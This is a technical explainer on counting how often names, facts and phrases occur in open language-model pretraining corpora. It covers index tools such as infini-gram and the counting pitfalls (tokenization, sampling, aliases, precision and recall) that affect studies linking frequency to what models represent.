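# Measuring how often content appeared in a language model's pretraining data

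## What a frequency count is supposed to measure

Pretraining frequency is the number of times a piece of content (a name, a phrase, a fact) occurred in a language model's pretraining text. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a neural network learns to predict the next word or part of a word across an enormous body of text. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, count content in that text because the counts often correlate with what they find in the network. For example, they may find that a common fact has a simple geometric form in the network but fail to find any form for a rare one. How strong the correlation looks depends partly on how they count, since a single fact can have several quite different counts, each correct under a different counting rule.

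A pretraining corpus is all the text that developers assemble for pretraining. It consists of documents, such as web pages, scientific papers and code files. A tokenizer cuts each document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training program then packs the tokens into training sequences of fixed length, so a long document is split across several sequences. In each training step, the program processes the next batch of sequences and adjusts the network's weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that developers save partway through training. Deduplication removes repeated or nearly repeated text from the corpus before training starts.

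Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), for example, trained Pythia, a suite of models from the research group EleutherAI, on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each. Each step therefore used 2,097,152 tokens, and the full run of 143,000 steps used about 300 billion. They saved 154 checkpoints of each model.

### Corpora that outsiders can search

For most models, only the developer can count how often content appeared in the pretraining data. OpenAI and Anthropic neither release their models for download nor disclose their training data, as CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* points out. Many other developers publish only the weights. *Puro-2B* (2026) calls these releases open-weight and distinguishes them from open-recipe releases, where the corpus, or a recipe for rebuilding it, is also public. Counting requires an open-recipe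 release, because a researcher needs both the text and a model trained on it.

The Pile is the oldest corpus in regular use for this work. It is an English-only collection from 22 sources, according to *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024). GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, and Pythia were both trained on it. The research institute Ai2 later built its first OLMo models on *Dolma* (2024), which contains three trillion English tokens of web pages, papers, code, books and encyclopedic text. For the next generation, OLMo 2, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) published OLMo-mix-1124 in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*. It has 3.08 billion documents, and over 95 percent of its tokens come from the web. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published Dolma 3 Mix in *Olmo 3*.

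| Corpus | Tokens | Models | How closely a count can follow training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Pile | 334 billion | GPT-J | Whole corpus only |
| The Pile | 334 billion | Pythia | Any training step |
| The Pile, deduplicated | 207 billion | Pythia-deduped | Any training step |
| Dolma | 3 trillion in its first release | OLMo 1B and 7B | Up to each checkpoint |
| OLMo-mix-1124 | 3.90 trillion | OLMo 2, from 1B to 32B | Up to each checkpoint |
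| Dolma 3 Mix | about 6 trillion | Olmo 3 7B and 32B | Up to each checkpoint |

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) lists OLMo 2's checkpoints, whose file names give the training step and the number of tokens processed so far. A researcher studying one of these checkpoints can tell from the name where in the data to stop counting.

More language models have recently been released with their training data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with its training datasets and major checkpoints, and the Abu Dhabi institute IFM released six K2 Horizon models in September 2026 with data, code and checkpoints. On 30 November 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presented five small models, explicitly in the tradition of Pythia, with their training data and 1,707 checkpoints. Most evidence on frequency still comes from the Pile, Dolma and OLMo-mix-1124.

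### From corpus to exposure

The count that should affect the model is exposure, the number of times it trained on a piece of content up to a given step. This can differ from the number of times the content appears in the corpus. The Pile has 334 billion tokens and the standard Pythia models trained on 300 billion, so about a tenth of the Pile was left out of their training. Biderman and colleagues urge anyone who wants accurate counts to use the data loaders they supply. The deduplicated Pile is smaller than the training run, so the Pythia models that use it went through it about one and a half times.

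The OLMo 2 models also differ by size in how many passes they made over the same corpus. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports one pass over OLMo-mix-1124 for the 1B and 7B models, 1.2 passes for the 13B and 1.5 for the 32B. A phrase that occurs 1,000 times in the mix therefore has an exposure of about 1,000 in the 7B model and about 1,500 in the 32B, if the text in the partial second pass is typical of the rest.

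Nearly every count in the literature is a case of one formula:

$$C(x) = \sum_{s \in S_t} g\big(n(x,s)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the content and $S_t$ is the collection of texts in the data up to training step $t$. The matcher is the rule that decides whether a stretch of text counts as an instance of $x$, and $n(x,s)$ is the number of matches it finds in text $s$. The function $g$ turns that number into the text's contribution, and $C(x)$ is the sum of the contributions. If $g(n)=n$, $C(x)$ is the number of occurrences. If $g(n)=1$ for $n>0$ and $g(0)=0$, a text that names Paris forty times adds the same amount as a text that names it once, and $C(x)$ is the document frequency when the texts are whole documents. If $x$ is a pair of terms, a match means that both appear in $s$, and $C(x)$ is a co-occurrence count.

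To use the formula, a researcher has to choose the matcher, the unit, the version of the corpus and the time. The matcher determines $n$. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counts the same entities in the same text in two legitimate ways, once by all the names that refer to an entity and once by a single written form. The unit depends on the size of $s$, which can be a sentence, a training sequence or a document, and on $g$, which determines whether repeats inside $s$ count. The version matters because a training mix can repeat some of the pool it was drawn from and leave out the rest. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, published both a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text and the mix of about 6 trillion that they drew from it for training. The time is $t$, the step at which the count stops.

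$C(x)$ equals exposure when $g(n)=n$, $S_t$ contains exactly the sequences that the training program processed (each as often as it processed them), and the matcher is right. The last condition is hard to meet because the corpus doesn't determine what counts as the content. For example, a document about Myanmar might contain the sentence "The government moved the capital to Naypyidaw", which doesn't name the country. Somebody has to decide whether such sentences are instances of the fact that Naypyidaw is the capital of Myanmar before exposure to that fact has a definite value.

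### One fact, several counts

The following numbers are invented. A model trains once on five documents in a fixed order. A match is a sentence that mentions both Myanmar and its capital. Some writers still call the country Burma, but no sentence uses both names.

| Order | Document | Sentences with "Myanmar" and "Naypyidaw" | Sentences with "Burma" and "Naypyidaw" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Encyclopedia article | 3 | 1 |
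| 2 | Copy of the article on another site | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | Travel blog | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | News report | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | Quiz page | 1 | 0 |

The obvious count takes the exact string "Myanmar" and every matching sentence in all five documents. It gives 10. Now change one choice at a time:

- A matcher that also accepts "Burma" gives 14.
- Counting documents instead of sentences gives 4.
- Deduplicating the corpus first removes the copied article and gives 7.
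- Stopping at a checkpoint after the third document gives 6.

If the researcher is studying the network at that checkpoint, the exposure she wants to measure is the number of sentences about the country, under either name, in the first three documents, which is 10. The obvious count also gave 10, but only because two errors happened to cancel. It missed four sentences about Burma and included four from documents the model had not yet processed. For another country the two errors would have different sizes, so a plausible total is poor evidence that the counting was sound.

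### Linear relational embeddings

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, ICLR 2025) examines whether the facts that a model represents linearly are the ones that were frequent in its pretraining data, which required all of these choices. Its test for linearity comes from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023).

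Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". As the network processes it, every token gets a hidden state, a long vector of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Let $s$ be the hidden state at the last token of the subject, "Miles Davis", in some middle layer (this $s$ is a vector and has nothing to do with the texts in the counting formula). Let $o$ be the hidden state in the last layer at the end of the prompt, from which the model produces its next token, "trumpet". Many non-linear operations lie between the two. A linear relational embedding, or LRE, replaces all of them with one affine map:

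$$o \approx W s + b$$

The same matrix $W$ and vector $b$ are used for every musician, because they belong to the relation, here "plays the instrument". Hernandez and colleagues write the network's computation as a function $F$ from $s$ to $o$ and take its matrix of derivatives (the Jacobian) at eight example subjects. If $J_i$ is the Jacobian at example $s_i$, then $W$ is the mean of the $J_i$ and $b$ is the mean of $F(s_i) - J_i s_i$. In practice the slope is too shallow, so they multiply $W$ by a constant $\beta$, usually above 1. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) explains that without $\beta$, the part of the output that all subjects share outweighs the part specific to each one, and the map returns nearly the same object for every subject.

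Faithfulness is one of two scores that measure how good an LRE is. It is the share of new subjects for which the map gives the same next token as the full network, whether or not that token is correct. Faithfulness can differ widely between relations that seem similar. When Rohweder and colleagues fitted LREs to Olmo 3 7B, it was 87.5 percent for the capitals of countries and 7.5 percent for the fathers of well-known people.

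Causality asks for more, because it uses the map to change the model's answer. Let $o'$ be the final state that leads to "guitar", which the researcher gets by running the same prompt with Cat Stevens. If the map is right, adding $\Delta s$ to the subject's state moves the output by $W \Delta s$, so the required edit is

$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

The researcher adds $\Delta s$ to the state for Miles Davis and lets the rest of the network run. The edit succeeds if the model now answers "guitar", and the causality score is the share of edits that succeed. (An exact inverse of $W$ can be numerically unstable, so Hernandez and colleagues use an approximate one that keeps only the strongest directions.)

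Both scores check only the first token of the object, which is a weakness for some relations. Rohweder and colleagues found that the model's answer about where a person studied began with "University" for 54 of 91 people. An LRE can predict that token without any information about the person. Merullo and colleagues preferred causality to faithfulness because of a related problem. A model early in training tends to give the same token for many prompts, and a map that always returns that token scores high on faithfulness.

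### The design of the Merullo study

Merullo and colleagues started with the 25 factual relations, such as a country's capital or a person's mother, in Hernandez and colleagues' dataset of 47 relations. These 25 relations contain 10,488 different subjects and objects. They dropped the relation between landmarks and continents from the analysis because 74 percent of its answers are Antarctica. They studied OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, which were trained on Dolma, and GPT-J, which was trained on the Pile. For OLMo they used eight checkpoints, at 41, 104, 209, 419, 628 and 838 billion tokens and at 1 and 2 trillion.

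Merullo and colleagues fitted a separate LRE for each relation and model from eight examples, each with a prompt that contained five solved cases. Hernandez and colleagues had used only examples that the model answered correctly. Merullo and colleagues dropped this requirement because they wanted the same eight examples at every checkpoint, and early checkpoints get many facts wrong. In their tests, the change made no notable difference to either score.

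They measured frequency by counting how often the subject and object occur together, assuming that a text with both "France" and "Paris" usually conveys how the two are related. They relied on earlier work by Elsahar and colleagues, which found this assumption quite accurate for factual relations. The three models in the study do not share one definition of frequency. In the terms of the formula, the count for OLMo uses exact token sequences as its matcher, training sequences as its unit, the reconstructed batches as its version of the corpus, and each checkpoint as its time. The original batches were unavailable for GPT-J, so its count uses whole documents and the entire Pile. If a document names a subject on its first page and the object twenty pages later, the count for GPT-J includes the pair and the count for OLMo probably leaves it out.

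Each relation has an average co-occurrence count and a causality score at each checkpoint. The researchers compare the two and report that they are closely related.

### Why researchers take the logarithm

Counts of names have a very long tail. In OLMo 2's corpus, "China" occurs 441 million times and "Luxembourg" 6.8 million, according to Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, and Luxembourg is hardly an obscure name. The objects in the Merullo study spread much further. These are their counts in the Pile:

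| Object | Occurrences | Base-10 logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caroline Bright (mother of the actor Will Smith) | 48 | 1.7 |
| Boötes (a constellation) | 2,817 | 3.4 |
| Princess Diana | 27,094 | 4.4 |
| Portuguese | 561,005 | 5.7 |
| Australia | 3,582,602 | 6.6 |

On a linear axis that runs up to Australia's count, the first three objects all lie within the first one percent. A Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits the points, would depend almost entirely on the few most common names. Taking the logarithm of the counts spreads the points out and puts pairs of counts with the same ratio the same distance apart. Chan and colleagues therefore compare two countries by the log of the ratio of their counts. France has 211.5 million mentions and Brazil 67.3 million, so they are as far apart as names with 314 mentions and 100.

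A log scale also assumes that ten more appearances matter a good deal to a network that has processed the content ten times, and very little to one that has processed it a million times. This seems likely, but using a log scale doesn't test it.

For anyone who worries about errors in counting, the useful property is that ratios become sums. If $E$ is the exposure and $C$ the count, then

$$\log C = \log E + \log \frac{C}{E}$$

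If the count is too low by the same factor for every item, the last term is constant, so all the points shift sideways by the same amount and the correlation doesn't change. A threshold in absolute numbers, such as "1,000 co-occurrences", does shift. The correlation changes only when the factor varies between items, as it does when one country has a second name and its neighbour doesn't.

An average count depends on how it is calculated. If four pairs in a relation have counts of 10, 10, 10 and 100,000, their ordinary mean is about 25,000, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 100. Zero has no logarithm, so researchers have to add one to every count or drop the content that never occurs. When Merullo and colleagues tried to predict counts from LRE scores, they kept only examples with a count above one, which excluded the rarest facts from the comparison.

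## Counting exact strings

The simplest matcher accepts only one exact sequence of characters or tokens. A program can apply it by reading the whole corpus, but each new string requires another pass through terabytes of text. Researchers therefore first build an index, a data structure that lets a program look up a string without reading the whole corpus.

### Suffix arrays

A suffix is the part of a text that runs from some position to the end, so a text of ten words has ten suffixes. A suffix array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes, in the alphabetical order of the suffixes themselves. Take the toy corpus "Paris is in France and Paris is in Texas too", number its words from 0 to 9 and ignore capitals:

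| Row | Suffix array | Suffix that starts there | Word before it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | and Paris is in Texas too | France |
| 1 | 3 | France and Paris is in Texas too | in |
| 2 | 2 | in France and Paris is in Texas too | is |
| 3 | 7 | in Texas too | is |
| 4 | 1 | is in France and Paris is in Texas too | Paris |
| 5 | 6 | is in Texas too | Paris |
| 6 | 0 | Paris is in France and Paris is in Texas too | (none) |
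| 7 | 5 | Paris is in Texas too | and |
| 8 | 8 | Texas too | in |
| 9 | 9 | too | Texas |

Sorting puts suffixes that begin with the same words next to each other, so the occurrences of "Paris is in" fill one unbroken block of rows. A program finds the ends of the block by binary search. It starts near the middle, at row 5. "Is in Texas too" comes before "Paris is in" in the alphabet, so the block must be further down. Row 8, "Texas too", comes after it, so the block must be further up. That leaves rows 6 and 7, and both begin with the phrase. The first match is in row 6 and the first row past the matches is row 8, so the count is 8 − 6 = 2. (One of the two is about Paris, Texas. An exact match has no way of telling.)

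Each comparison halves the number of rows left to search, so a trillion rows need about 40 comparisons for each end of the block. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays for corpora totaling five trillion tokens. Their index, also called infini-gram, takes seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the suffix array. The index for RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, took up 10 terabytes, and one machine with 128 processors built it in about two days. The older method is to count all phrases of a fixed length in advance. A table of every five-token phrase in RedPajama would fill 28 terabytes and couldn't be used to look up a six-token phrase.

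Infini-gram keeps the index on disk. In *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), Liu reports that one search takes about 80 disk reads, or 20 milliseconds on average. A query of 1,000 tokens takes about as long as a query of two. Large corpora have to be split into several arrays, and their counts are added together.

*Cascade* (Khan, 2026) builds suffix arrays on a graphics processor, using a different method from infini-gram's, and reproduced infini-gram's counts in every test. This agreement is reassuring because infini-gram's builder cuts comparisons short when it merges sorted pieces, which could in principle put very long repeated passages in the wrong order.

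### The FM-index

A suffix array takes up several times as much space as the text. An FM-index takes up less space than the text because it replaces the text and most of the suffix array with a compressed list of the word before each suffix, in the suffix array's order. The same word often appears several times in a row in this list ("is, is, Paris, Paris"), which makes the list easy to compress, and a program can rebuild the whole text from it.

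Counting with this column works backwards through the phrase. Suppose that the part of the phrase matched so far fills the rows from $a$ up to, but not including, $b$. Putting the word $c$ in front of it gives a new block:

$$a' = C(c) + r(c,a), \qquad b' = C(c) + r(c,b)$$

Here $C(c)$ is the number of rows whose suffix begins with a word earlier in the alphabet than $c$, and $r(c,a)$ is the number of times $c$ appears in the last column above row $a$. The search for "Paris is in" starts with "in", which fills rows 2 and 3, so $a=2$ and $b=4$. Four rows begin with a word earlier than "is", and the last column has no "is" above row 2 and two above row 4, so the new block has $a=4+0=4$ and $b=4+2=6$. The same step for "Paris" gives $a=6+0=6$ and $b=6+2=8$, and the count is again $8-6=2$.

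In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to web text, using bytes instead of words. Their index keeps only one in 32 entries of the suffix array, which the program uses to locate matches, and is 0.44 times the size of the corpus. The drawback is that search time grows with the length of the query, because the program needs a step for every byte. A search takes up to 0.4 seconds for ten characters, and 25 seconds for 1,000 characters in the largest corpus.

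Vu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Koala*, earlier built a similar index over most of the pretraining text of OPT, a language model from Meta. They removed near-duplicates and standardized the punctuation before indexing, so Koala's counts are for the cleaned text.

### Inverted indexes

Like the index at the back of a book, an inverted index lists the documents that contain each word, usually with the word's positions. To find a phrase, a program looks up every word in it and keeps the documents where the words appear next to each other in the right order. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, use Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine of this kind, for the search half of their toolkit, WIMBD. With it they count the documents that mention a word or phrase and run queries with AND and OR. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes how to build such an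 index for pretraining text that is too large for one machine. Separate Elasticsearch instances each index a part of the text, and the researcher merges the parts afterwards.

Elasticsearch passes text through an analyzer before indexing it. The default analyzer splits the text at word boundaries, drops most punctuation and changes capitals to lower case. It treats queries the same way, so a search for "New York" also finds "NEW YORK".

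The other half of WIMBD counts every phrase in the corpus. There are too many different ten-word phrases to hold in memory, so the program uses a hash function to assign each phrase to a slot in a table of limited size. If two phrases share a slot, the table gives their combined count for either one. These collisions are much less common for single words, because there are far fewer distinct words than distinct phrases.

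Xu and colleagues compare the storage that the three kinds of index need:

| Tool | Unit of comparison | Index size relative to the text | Time for one count | Corpora |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| infini-gram | Tokens | About 6 times | About 20 milliseconds | OLMo-mix-1124, Dolma 1.7, DCLM-baseline, RedPajama, the Pile, C4 |
| infini-gram mini | Bytes | 0.44 times | Under a second for a name, longer for a passage | The Pile, DCLM-baseline, seven Common Crawl releases |
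| WIMBD | Analyzed words | About 2 times | Longer for phrases made of common words | The Pile, C4, RedPajama and seven others |

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, and DCLM-baseline is a filtered selection from it that makes up about 95 percent of OLMo-mix-1124. The lists of corpora for the first two tools come from their documentation as of June 2026. infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* covers the Common Crawl releases from January to July 2025, about 65 terabytes of text. Neither tool covers Dolma 3 Mix, which Olmo 3 was trained on. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) links to the dataset's files, so researchers studying Olmo 3 can build their own index.

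Counts from another corpus are a poor substitute for counts from the model's own pretraining data. In the single-author preprint *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) counted how often 747 sentences from six famous novels appeared in OLMo-mix-1124 and in the Pile. The rank correlation between the two sets of counts was only 0.15. In a first sample, one sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in OLMo-mix-1124 and about ten times in the Pile, while a sentence from the Sherlock Holmes stories appeared five times in OLMo-mix-1124 and fourteen times in the Pile.

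None of these indexes can stop at a training step. For that, researchers search the training batches themselves, with tools such as Batch Search.

### Combined queries are often estimates

Infini-gram can also count the places where two terms occur near each other, such as a country and its capital. Counts for these "A AND B" queries may be approximate, unlike counts for a single string, which are always exact. The program checks which occurrences of the two terms are close together. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, "close" means at most 100 tokens apart by default. If a term has more than 50,000 matches, the program estimates the total from a random sample of 50,000 and sets the "approx" field in its response to "true".

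The error can be large. infini-gram's *Python Package* gives an example from the Pile's validation set, a small part of the corpus that developers keep out of training. "This" occurs 739,845 times there and "that" 1,866,317 times.

| Largest number of matches examined per term | Count for "this AND that" |
| --- | --- |
| 50,000 (the default) | 982,128 |
| 500,000 | 430,527 |
| 2,000,000 (all of them) | 480,107 |

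The default estimate is about twice the true number, and the second estimate is 10 percent too low. The count also depends on how far apart the phrases are allowed to be. "Natural language processing" and "deep learning" occur together 6 times within 100 tokens and 14 times within 1,000.

Country names appear far more often than these limits allow. The online service examines at most 500,000 matches per term, so it can't count exactly how often even Luxembourg, which has 6.8 million mentions, appears together with another term. The Python package has no upper limit, but it needs a local copy of the index, which takes 2.5 tebibytes for the Pile and 20 for Dolma 1.7.

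A sampled count for two common words can be zero if the sampled occurrences of one are nowhere near those of the other. The documentation gives "birds AND oil" as an example. According to infini-gram's *CHANGELOG* (2024), combined counts were added on 8 May 2024 and the "approx" field on 6 June, so some older results lack this warning.

### How formatting changes the count

The three kinds of index can give different counts for the same name in the same corpus. This is what a search for "New York" finds in each, with Elasticsearch at its default settings:

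| Text in the corpus | infini-gram (tokens) | infini-gram mini (bytes) | Elasticsearch (words) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| in New York | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (New York) | No | Yes | Yes |
| NEW YORK | No | No | Yes |
| New-York | No | No | Yes |
| "New" and "York" on separate lines | No | No | Yes |
| New Yorker | Depends on the tokenizer | Yes | No |

The second row is the least obvious. Many tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word itself, so "New" after a space and "New" after a bracket, a quotation mark or a line break are different tokens. For the query "University of Washington", infini-gram looks for three tokens that each begin with a space. Its count for RedPajama, 2,349,754, therefore leaves out any occurrence that directly follows a bracket or a line break. To include these, the researcher can submit a second query as a list of token numbers, using the version of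 the first token that has no space. No occurrence can match both queries, so she can add the two counts. In a byte index, adding them would count some occurrences twice, because a search for "New York" already includes every case with a space in front.

Capitalization causes both undercounts and overcounts. The first two tools treat "Turkey" and "TURKEY" as different strings, so a search for "Turkey" misses headlines in all capitals. Elasticsearch ignores case, so it counts "Turkey" the country together with "turkey" the bird, and "US" together with "us".

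Short strings also appear inside longer words. In a byte index, "Niger" matches the first five letters of "Nigeria". Subtracting the count for "Nigeri" removes most of these matches. A token index avoids the problem only if the tokenizer splits the longer word differently. If it splits "Nigeria" into "Niger" and "ia", every mention of Nigeria counts as a mention of Niger.

Typographic variants affect all three tools. The apostrophe in "Côte d'Ivoire" can be straight or curly, and the "ô" can be one character or an "o" followed by a separate accent. Each combination is a different string, so an exact count for Côte d'Ivoire will miss a larger share of its mentions than an exact count for Ghana. Counting mentions of a country with two different names, such as Burma and Myanmar, requires an alias list.

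A phrase's length in tokens can also differ from its length in words. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, counted all the three-token sequences in a set of quiz questions. One question is about who wrote the *Communist Manifesto*. Their tokenizer splits "Manifesto" into "Man", "if" and "esto", so this single word is a three-token sequence, and so is the phrase " for the Communist". The word occurs 1.6 million times in the parts of RedPajama they searched, and the phrase occurs 56,000 times. Most of that difference arises because one sequence is a single word and the other is a phrase.

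The index often uses a different tokenizer from the model's. Infini-gram's index of OLMo-mix-1124 uses the Llama 2 tokenizer and has 4.58 trillion tokens, compared with 3.90 trillion under OLMo 2's own tokenizer. Searching for the exact tokens the model saw therefore requires an index built with the model's tokenizer.

### Exact counts as a floor

Nik Khah calls the exact count of a sentence a floor, meaning the true exposure can be higher but not lower. A copy with a curly quote, different punctuation or different line breaks doesn't match, although the model still learned from it. The OLMo 2 models also finish pretraining on a separate mix of data that the index of OLMo-mix-1124 doesn't cover. Infini-gram has another index, for the instruction-tuned 13B model, that includes this mix, but it also includes data from later fine-tuning, so its counts aren't limited to pretraining.

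This argument works for the sentences Nik Khah studied, which are 10 to 16 words long and specific to one book, but not for short strings. Many matches for "Paris" aren't about the French capital, and even a fairly long phrase can match in the wrong context. In Liu's example, an answer about Céline Dion contains "has been involved in philanthropy", and the same words occur in the training data, but about someone else. For a short name, the exact count may be above or below the exposure the researcher wants to measure.

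A longer string is more specific, but it is more likely to miss copies that are formatted differently. Nik Khah took twelve passages from the middle of six novels and extended each one from 6 to 40 words, counting matches at every step. The count can only stay level or fall, since every copy of the longer passage contains the shorter one. For most passages it stayed level up to 40 words, which means the corpus contains whole copies of the book. For a few it dropped by about a factor of ten past 25 words, and for one it reached zero by the tenth word. A paragraph of 140 words usually has a count of zero, even for a book with many copies in the corpus. A zero for a long passage is therefore weak evidence that the model never trained on it.

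A zero can also come from a technical failure. If the index is offline, or the service rejects a query because there have been too many, a script that doesn't check for errors records the missing answer as a count of zero. Nik Khah starts every batch of queries with "It is a truth universally acknowledged", the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, and the program saves no results if that returns zero. Without this check, even famous sentences would be recorded as unseen during a few minutes of downtime, and the mistake would be hard to spot afterwards.

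### Averaging the counts of a whole prompt

A complete question rarely appears word for word in a corpus, so its exact count is usually zero. To get a number for it anyway, Zhang and colleagues cut it into overlapping n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ tokens, and average their counts:

$$S(z) = \frac{1}{|G(z)|} \sum_{g \in G(z)} \mathrm{Count}(g)$$

Here $z$ is the prompt and $G(z)$ is the set of its n-grams. The result is supposed to measure how well the corpus covers the prompt. Vu and colleagues published counts for the phrase "plastic bags floating in the ocean" that make it easy to see what the average does. They use words instead of tokens. These are the figures for Pile-CC, the part of the Pile that comes from Common Crawl:

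| Words per n-gram | Mean count | Most common n-gram | Its count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 235,690,957 | the | 1,056,004,732 |
| 2 | 18,298,147 | in the | 91,136,626 |
| 3 | 14,694 | in the ocean | 44,233 |
| 4 | 205 | floating in the ocean | 580 |
| 5 | 8.5 | plastic bags floating in the | 13 |
| 6 | 4 | (the whole phrase) | 4 |

The mean for word pairs depends almost entirely on the count of "in the", which makes up 99.6 percent of the total. "Bags floating" occurs only 77 times, and dropping that count to zero would not visibly change the mean. Two prompts can therefore get nearly the same score even when the corpus covers the subject of only one.

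Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem by dropping any n-gram if more than 66 percent of its words are on a standard list of very common words. For the plastic bags, this lowers the mean for pairs from 18 million to about 89,000 and the mean for triples from 14,694 to 30.5. The mean for triples falls so far because "floating in the" and "in the ocean" are both two-thirds common words, just over the limit, and are therefore dropped. Since such a small filtering decision can change the score by a factor of almost 500, the score needs to be reported together with the filter. Averaging the logarithms instead also helps, and gives about 75,000 for the unfiltered pairs.

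Zhang and colleagues also tried a second score, which divides the count of each n-gram by the count of the same n-gram without its last token and averages the logarithms of these ratios. They add $10^{-8}$ to both counts to avoid dividing by zero. If the shorter sequence occurs 1,000 times and the full one never occurs, the logarithm is about −25, enough to dominate the average. But if neither occurs, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, the highest possible value and the same as when the last token always follows the shorter sequence.

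Vu and colleagues report the share of n-grams that reach some minimum count, rather than an average of the counts. In Pile-CC, four of the five pairs in the plastic bags phrase occur at least 100 times, as do two of the four triples. No single n-gram can dominate this score, but the score depends on the minimum chosen.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether counts help to detect hallucinations, which are false answers that a model gives as if they were true. Averaged counts were weak predictors. For general quiz questions, the average count of the prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For questions about a given passage, it had no measurable relation to whether the answer was true, while the exact count of the answer did much better. Adding counts to the probability that the model assigned to its answer improved detection somewhat, but the combined version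 also included the probability of the prompt, so the counts may not account for all of the improvement.

### Checks before using a string count

Most of the errors above are easy to find, and the checks take less time than a new set of experiments:

1. **Reproduce a known number.** Besides a string that is certain to be present, query one with a published count. "Natural language processing" occurs 76 times in infini-gram's index of the Pile's validation set. This also catches a wrong tokenizer. The Python package takes token numbers as input, and the same numbers stand for different words in another tokenizer, so the query can return a plausible count for the wrong phrase.
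2. **Read the whole answer.** If the answer has a field named "error", there is no count to use, and a missing count is different from a zero. The online service also returns the tokens that it searched for, which show whether the first one includes a space.
3. **Count the same string in two kinds of index.** Infini-gram and infini-gram mini both cover the Pile and DCLM-baseline. The byte count should be at least as high as the token count. If it is much higher, the token query is missing some positions or the byte query is picking up longer words.
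4. **Read about a hundred matches, chosen at random.** The matches come out of a suffix array sorted by the text that follows them, so the first hundred may all be copies of one page. If 70 of a random hundred are about the right thing, the usable count is about 70 percent of the total, give or take 9 points.
5. **Vary the length.** Add a few words to the string and take a few away. If the count collapses after one extra word, look for a difference in formatting at that point.
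6. **Write down the exact query and the exact index.** In 2024, infini-gram announced that it would withdraw its index of Dolma 1.6 in favor of Dolma 1.7. Nobody can repeat a count "in Dolma" without the version, the strings and, for combined queries, the limits on distance and sample size.

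## Counting an entity that has several names

Sports writers call the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, "the Bills", "Buffalo", "the team" and "they". An exact search for "Buffalo Bills" misses these mentions, which makes the count too low. A search for "Buffalo" finds some of them, but it also matches mentions of the city and the animal, which inflate the count. Searching for more names usually finds more mentions of the entity but also adds more false matches.

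### Recall and precision

Let $T$ be the true number of mentions of an entity and $C$ the number of matches that the matcher finds, of which $M$ are correct. Recall is the share of the true mentions that it finds, $R = M/T$. Precision is the share of its matches that are correct, $P = M/C$. Both $RT$ and $PC$ equal $M$, so

$$C = T \cdot \frac{R}{P}, \qquad \log C = \log T + \log R - \log P$$

On a log scale, the error in a count is log recall minus log precision. Suppose a corpus mentions the Buffalo Bills football team 10,000 times. A search for "Buffalo Bills" finds 3,000 of these mentions and nothing else, so recall is 0.3, precision is 1 and the count is 3,000. A search for "Buffalo" finds 4,000 of them plus 36,000 mentions of other things, so recall is 0.4, precision is 0.1 and the count is 40,000. The base-10 errors are −0.52 and +0.60, and the second count is 13 times the first. If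 recall and precision are equal, the count is right even if many of the matches are wrong.

The example below uses invented numbers to compare a constant error, which only shifts every log count by the same amount, with an error that varies between entities. The score could be any property of the model that a researcher compares with frequency.

| Entity | Score | True count | Count if recall is 0.4 and precision 0.8 for all | Recall and precision that vary | Resulting count |
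| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2 | 100 | 50 | 1 and 0.01 | 10,000 |
| B | 0.3 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1,000 |
| C | 0.5 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.1 and 1 | 1,000 |
| D | 0.6 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 1 and 1 | 100,000 |
| E | 0.9 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 0.1 and 1 | 100,000 |
| Correlation of score and log count | | 0.98 | 0.98 | | 0.64 |

Every count in the fourth column is half the true count, and the correlation stays at 0.98. The correlation drops to 0.64 in the last column. Entity A might be a band whose name is an everyday word, and C and E might be entities that most writers call by another name.

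Researchers can estimate the matcher's precision $P$ by reading a random sample of its matches. Recall $R$ is harder to estimate because the matches don't include the mentions that the matcher missed. Researchers need texts chosen in some other way, such as pages that link to the entity's Wikipedia article. They mark every mention in these texts and check what share the matcher finds. If the matcher's original count is $C$, the corrected count is $C \cdot P/R$. Researchers have to decide beforehand whether "they" counts as a mention, since that changes the true count $T$. They also need separate estimates for different kinds of entity, because multiplying every count by the same average correction wouldn't change the correlation.

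Sorting entities by how ambiguous their names are is a good way to check for false matches. *To Know or Not To Know?* (2024) estimates ambiguity from the number of pages listed on a name's Wikipedia disambiguation page, such as the one for "Jaguar". If the points far from the trend line mostly represent names with long disambiguation pages, false matches are the likely cause.

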